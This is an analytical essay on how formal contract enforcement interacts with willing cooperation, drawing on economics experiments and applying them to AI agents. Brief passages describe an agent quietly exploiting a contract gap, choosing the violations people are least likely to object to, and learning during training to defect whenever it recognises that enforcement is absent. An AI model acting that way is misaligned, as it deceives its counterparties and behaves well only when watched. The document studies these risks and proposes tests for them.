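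The worker understands that the contract has implied terms. Breaking the vase could lead to a deduction from pay, dismissal, a bad reputation or shame. Both parties know this when they sign, so they can risk signing a contract with gaps. The employer expects the worker to avoid breaking things, and the worker expects not to have to finish the job if the employer locks the door.

The proposal has two parts, which correspond to the two columns of the first table. The AI system would first learn to predict whether a community would judge an action wrongful in its context. It would then attach a penalty to such actions when choosing what to do. The penalty depends on how people would judge the action, and need not depend on whether they will find out. An agent built this way would have a reason to check its sources even if nobody could prove it had not.

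Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider building in a fixed list of values as impossible as writing a complete contract, and they do not want developers to attempt it. Breaking the vase can be right, for example if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need. But it may be wrong if the vase is sacred and the injured people believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. The system would have to learn how a community settles such questions.

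Learning norms also differs from learning what an individual wants. The grocery chain's manager might prefer the producer's agent to deliver extra forecasts for free, but an agent that knew the norms of the trade would know that the manager has no right to expect them. Norms can thus limit generosity as well as selfishness, which a simple weight on others' welfare does not do.

Finding the right norm can be difficult. An agent that had learned only from statutes and court decisions would have misjudged what the manufacturers in Macaulay's study expected when a buyer cancelled an order. Agents from different countries or trades may bring different norms to the same contract, and some dealings between AI agents have no settled norm yet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield presented their idea in 2018 as a research programme. They did not test it, and they left open whether AI systems would need special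 legal institutions to resolve doubtful cases.

The skills in this proposal are also risky without the dispositions. An agent has to notice a gap and work out what each possible reading would be worth, whether it wants to fill the gap fairly or profit from it. If a drafting agent of the kind that Ciliberto and colleagues proposed finds a gap before the parties sign, it can warn both sides or keep quiet and use the gap later. Knowledge of norms can also help a dishonest agent choose the violations that people are least likely to object to.

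A test that measures only skill at finding gaps would therefore give both agents the same score. A more informative test would give the agent a draft contract with a gap that favours its own principal, and record whether the agent points out the gap before the other side signs.

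## Whether enforcement strengthens or weakens willing cooperation

A fine and an agent's goodwill can together produce cooperation that neither would produce alone. In the forecast example, an agent gains 1 by defecting. Suppose the enforcer can make a defector pay the other firm a fine *f*, and the agent gives weight *λ* to everyone's total payoff when it chooses. The agent then cooperates if *f* + *λ* is above 1. A fine of 0.8 cannot deter a selfish agent (*λ* = 0), but it can deter any agent with *λ* above 0.2.

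This sum assumes that the fine leaves *λ* unchanged. An agent with a *λ* of 0.6 that faces a new fine of 0.5 has a total of 1.1, so it cooperates. If the fine also lowers its *λ* to 0.4, the total is 0.9 and it defects. Economists call such a loss of goodwill crowding out, and the opposite crowding in. Enforcement can also affect self-interested cooperation by changing what the parties lose when a relationship ends.

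### How a better contract can destroy a relationship

In an earlier example, the grocery chain promised a research company a bonus for careful monthly reports, but no court could enforce that promise. The firms gain 3 a month, and the company needs a bonus of at least 2. With an 80 per cent chance of another month, the chain can credibly promise a bonus of up to four times what the firms would lose each month if they stopped working together.

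Suppose a new kind of formal contract, based on things a court can check, would give the firms a joint gain of 2.6 without any trust. They would then lose only 0.4 a month if trust broke down, so the largest credible bonus would be 1.6. That is too small to sustain careful work under the old arrangement. The firms would end up with 2.6 instead of 3 because the new contract means they lose less when a promise is broken.

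A formal contract can also save a relationship that would otherwise fail. If the chance that the relationship lasts another month is only 38 per cent, a gain of 3 supports a bonus of at most 1.84, which is too small. A contract that is worthless by itself but adds 0.5 to the gain while the firms trust each other would raise that limit to 2.15.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, modelled how formal contracts can strengthen or weaken willing cooperation between a firm and a worker. The firm can write a contract about a measurable result, but the measure sometimes rewards the wrong actions. Sears, for example, paid its car mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorised, and some mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work. The firm can also promise a discretionary bonus for the worker's real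 contribution, which both can see but neither can prove. If the firm breaks that promise, the worker never trusts another like it but will still accept a formal contract that pays enough.

The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical cases, in which a successful outcome is worth 100 to the firm. Distortion is the variance in how strongly effort affects the measured result, so a perfect measure has a distortion of 0.

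| Distortion of the formal measure | Profit from a formal contract alone | Discretionary bonus in the best combination | Profit from the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal measure | – | 69 | 5.6 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 73 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |

With a distortion of 4, a formal contract alone would lose money, so the firm cannot fall back on it. A small formal bonus still makes the relationship more valuable, which lets the firm promise a larger discretionary bonus. With a distortion of 1, the formal contract is a tolerable fallback, and the firm can credibly promise almost no discretionary bonus. Profit doesn't return to 5.6 until distortion falls to about 0.1. In the 1994 published version, Baker and colleagues note that effective formal contracts can rule out even a relational contract that would have achieved the best possible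 outcome.

The damage arises because a firm that breaks an informal promise can still fall back on formal contracts. If it lost access to those as well, the same formulas would give a profit of 6.2 at a distortion of 0.5, close to the maximum. A platform for AI agents could try to remove this fallback by excluding firms that break informal promises, but it would have to act on complaints that nobody can prove.

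### Strict terms that the parties keep relaxing

Baker and colleagues assume that trust, once broken, never returns. Miller and colleagues instead let the parties renegotiate everything at the start of each period, even after a betrayal. In their model, a court enforces the written contract, and the prospect of future dealings sustains the rest of the agreement. If the talks fail, the previous contract stays in force for that period, and the parties expect to agree in the next one.

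In the paper's main example, a manager pays for an inspection system that can catch a worker slacking. Effort costs the worker 0.25 and is worth 1 to the manager, and a system that catches slacking with probability *μ* costs *μ*/2. Both value a payoff next period at 0.75 of the same payoff now, and they have equal bargaining power. If the contract must set the same *μ* in every period, *μ* must be at least 53 per cent, and together they gain 0.48 per period.

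The joint gain rises to 0.64 if the contract instead sets *μ* at 22 per cent for the current period and 100 per cent for every later one. At the start of each period, the parties reduce that period's *μ* to 22 per cent and leave the later ones at 100, so full inspection never takes place.

The strict terms affect the worker's effort through bargaining. If the inspection caught the worker slacking, both sides expect failed talks to lead to a period of hard work under full inspection, so the worker has to accept a poor deal. After a good result, they expect failed talks to lead to a period without work, so the manager offers more. Full inspection widens the gap between the two deals, which gives the worker a stronger reason to make an effort today, even under light inspection.

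Formal and informal incentives support each other here. Miller and colleagues compare the result to organisations with strict attendance rules that managers seldom enforce. In the example, the parties gain even more if the contract lets the manager choose between strict and mild inspection.

The arrangement requires parties that reliably renegotiate. If they don't, full inspection takes effect and the joint gain falls to 0.25. The language models in Huang and colleagues' fishing simulation rarely changed even inefficient rules, so they would have been poorly suited to such a contract.

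### Enforcement that works half the time

These models take the parties' preferences as given. In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) asked whether enforcement changes how trustworthy people are. They ran six sessions of nine rounds each, with a total of 154 participants at Berkeley and Harvard. In each round, one player could trust the other or decline to deal, which gave both players $0.50. If trusted, the second player could keep the agreement, which gave both players $1.50, or break it.

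After a breach, chance decided whether enforcement worked. If it worked, the first player still received $1.50 and the second received $1.20. If it failed, the first player received $0.20 and the second received $2.50.

| Chance that enforcement works | Second player's average from breaking the agreement | First player's average after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
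| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

With a 90 per cent chance of enforcement, breaking the agreement earns less on average than the $1.50 from keeping it, so even selfish players keep it. With a 10 per cent chance, a first player should trust only people who seem honest, so honest people get more deals. At 50 per cent, trusting a cheat still earns more on average than the $0.50 from declining, so first players have no reason to be selective, and cheats earn more than honest people. Bohnet and colleagues assumed that profitable dispositions spread, so their theory predicts that trustworthiness will become less common under medium enforcement, become more common under weak enforcement, and stay the same under strong enforcement.

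The chance of enforcement varied between sessions in the first three rounds but was 10 per cent in every session from round 4, so enforcement largely disappeared for some groups. The next table shows how many agreements second players kept in the five sessions where partners changed every round.

| Enforcement in rounds 1–3 | Round 3 | Round 4, after the change to 10% | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
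| 90% (one session) | 12 of 14 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% (two sessions) | 7 of 23 | 2 of 7 | 8 of 12 |
| 10% throughout (two sessions) | 6 of 8 | 8 of 13 | 10 of 12 |

Strong enforcement had produced good conduct, but once it ended, most second players in that group broke their agreements. The group then recovered, and the share of agreements kept across the five sessions rose from 41 per cent in round 4 to 77 per cent in round 9. Of the 69 second players, 33 switched from breaking agreements to keeping them, and none switched back.

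The numbers are small and do not confirm the proposed mechanism. First players learned only the group's totals, so they could not favour honest individuals, and a second player still earned more by cheating. People may have become more honest because they saw that cheating was making others unwilling to deal. In the sixth session, where partners stayed the same, every first player trusted in round 8 and none did in round 9, as one would expect if cooperation had depended on the prospect of future dealings.

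### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted the parents who arrived late at ten centres over 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six centres charged 10 shekels, less than three dollars, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals at these centres rose from an average of 8.0 per centre a week to 16.4 while the fine applied. After the centres dropped the fine in week 17, the average was 18.7. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10.0 to 8.3.

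Gneezy and Rustichini offer more than one explanation. Parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy, instead of an imposition on the teacher. The original contract also did not specify a penalty, so parents might have feared that a centre would eventually exclude their child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still knew this after the fine was cancelled.

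The same researchers found the effect again in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Lateness rose at six centres after they introduced the same fine, and rose further after they removed it. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before.

But fines can also reduce lateness. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late arrivals fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents and explained the burden on staff. Its fines increased with the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst penalty. The study compares one town before and after the change, so it can't show which feature mattered.

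A laboratory experiment suggests that the effect of a fine depends on who receives it. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task that a partner had to do if they did not. A fine payable to the partner had no effect on average performance, but it made prosocial participants less likely to do the task and selfish ones more likely. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, prosocial participants became more likely to do the task.

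This makes contracts harder to design. If the fine goes to the injured firm, that firm has a reason not to waive it, but the other firm may seem to have bought the right to breach the contract. Paying the fine to a third party avoids that impression, but gives both firms a reason to cancel it.

Control can reduce willing cooperation even without a fine. In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one player chose how much to give another, who received double that amount. The recipient could require a small minimum beforehand. Most givers gave less when the recipient did so, and many saw the requirement as a sign of distrust.

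### What could carry over to AI agents

An AI agent may not resent being controlled, although a model trained on human writing might imitate people who do. Two other explanations for crowding out do not depend on feelings. An agent that reads a contract with a fine of 0.5 may infer, as the parents perhaps did, that breaking the contract will bring nothing worse than the fine. And if principals copy the most profitable agents, enforcement that works half the time could make dishonest agents more common. With Bohnet and colleagues' payoffs, an agent that always cheats would earn $1.85 per deal, compared with $1.50 for an honest one, and the cheating agent's partners would still accept its offers.

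Training adds a further risk. Suppose an agent learns by trial and error in the forecast game with a fine of 1.5. Against a cooperator, a careful forecast earns it 2 and a careless one 1.5. Training would therefore reward an agent that forecasts carefully to keep its promises just as much as one that does so to avoid fines. If training also includes periods without enforcement that the agent can recognise, the agent will probably learn to defect in them.

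Language models respond to what they are told about enforcement. Grok 4.1 Fast broke a contract more often when it expected no enforcement, and the models that Sajja and colleagues tested broke far fewer contracts when a prompt mentioned losing future ones. These are reactions to instructions, so they don't show what a model would learn from enforcement.

Huang and colleagues' hidden-effort experiment gives a weak hint that enforcement crowds out willing cooperation. They tested five models in two games without telling them to be selfish or prosocial. In nine of the ten comparisons, the models reached the best joint outcome less often with an enforced contract than with an unenforced one, but the margins of error overlap in every case. Badly written contracts could also explain the difference, since a mistaken fine does harm only if it is enforced.

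### Whether contracts and prosocial motives replace each other

Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts and prosocial motives are substitutes when a contract can cover everything that matters, and complements when it cannot. Their evidence for substitution comes from the games without hidden effort, where prosocial models outperformed selfish ones by only 16 percentage points under enforced contracts. They could not statistically distinguish this gap from zero, but their data are also compatible with a gap well above 16 points.

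The evidence that contracts and prosocial motives are complements is weaker. In economics, two things are complements if each makes the other more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, replacing the selfish prompt with the prosocial one raised efficiency by 99.5 points without a contract and by 61 points with an enforced one. The contract made the prosocial prompt less valuable, so the two were substitutes even in this game. Huang and colleagues did show that contracts could not fully replace prosocial motives.

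The fishing simulation does not fit the claim well either. Prosocial prompts raised the catch slightly more when the fish stock always doubled than when its growth was random. Under the claim, they should have added little when the stock always doubled, because agents could have written a perfect rule, which was harder to do with random growth. The comparison is rough because the averages include games without a contract, but it suggests that the terms agents actually choose for a contract matter more than the terms available to them.

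The experiments were very unlikely to show that contracts and prosocial prompts complement each other. The prosocial prompt told models to care only about the group's total, and such agents do almost as well as possible without a contract. Combining fines with concern for others would matter more when neither *f* nor *λ* is large enough to prevent defection alone but their sum is. In the forecast example, a fine of 0.6 and a *λ* of 0.5 prevent defection only when combined. Testing this would require agents with moderate concern for others and fines too small to work alone.

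### Removing the enforcer after training

Huang and colleagues set the agents' motives with prompts and kept each group under one type of contract, so their results cannot show whether enforcement changes motives. Researchers could run a better test by training copies of one model on the forecast exchange, fining some for every defection and others for only half of their defections. They would then stop the training, remove the fines and measure how often each copy cooperated.

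The original model is a better benchmark than copies trained without fines, because it shows how willing the model was to cooperate before it met an enforcer. Copies trained without fines would probably learn to defect, so almost any other group would look cooperative beside them. The researchers could also train some copies to cooperate by letting them meet the same partners repeatedly. If these copies cooperated more in a final, one-off exchange than copies trained with fines, that would suggest that how a model learns to cooperate affects how much cooperation remains afterwards.

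The researchers should tell some copies that the fines have ended and tell others nothing. A copy that defects only when it knows the fines have ended has probably learned to avoid fines. If a copy still cooperates when it knows, the training has had a more lasting effect, which could be habit or concern for the other firm. Adding a choice between high and low effort, which the fines never covered, would help distinguish the two, because a habit of avoiding fined actions gives an agent no reason to work hard.

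Finally, the researchers could resume training without the fines. Bohnet and colleagues' participants began keeping their agreements again within a few rounds after strong enforcement ended. A model that learns only from its own payoffs would more likely become less careful, because each careless forecast would earn it 1 more than a careful one.
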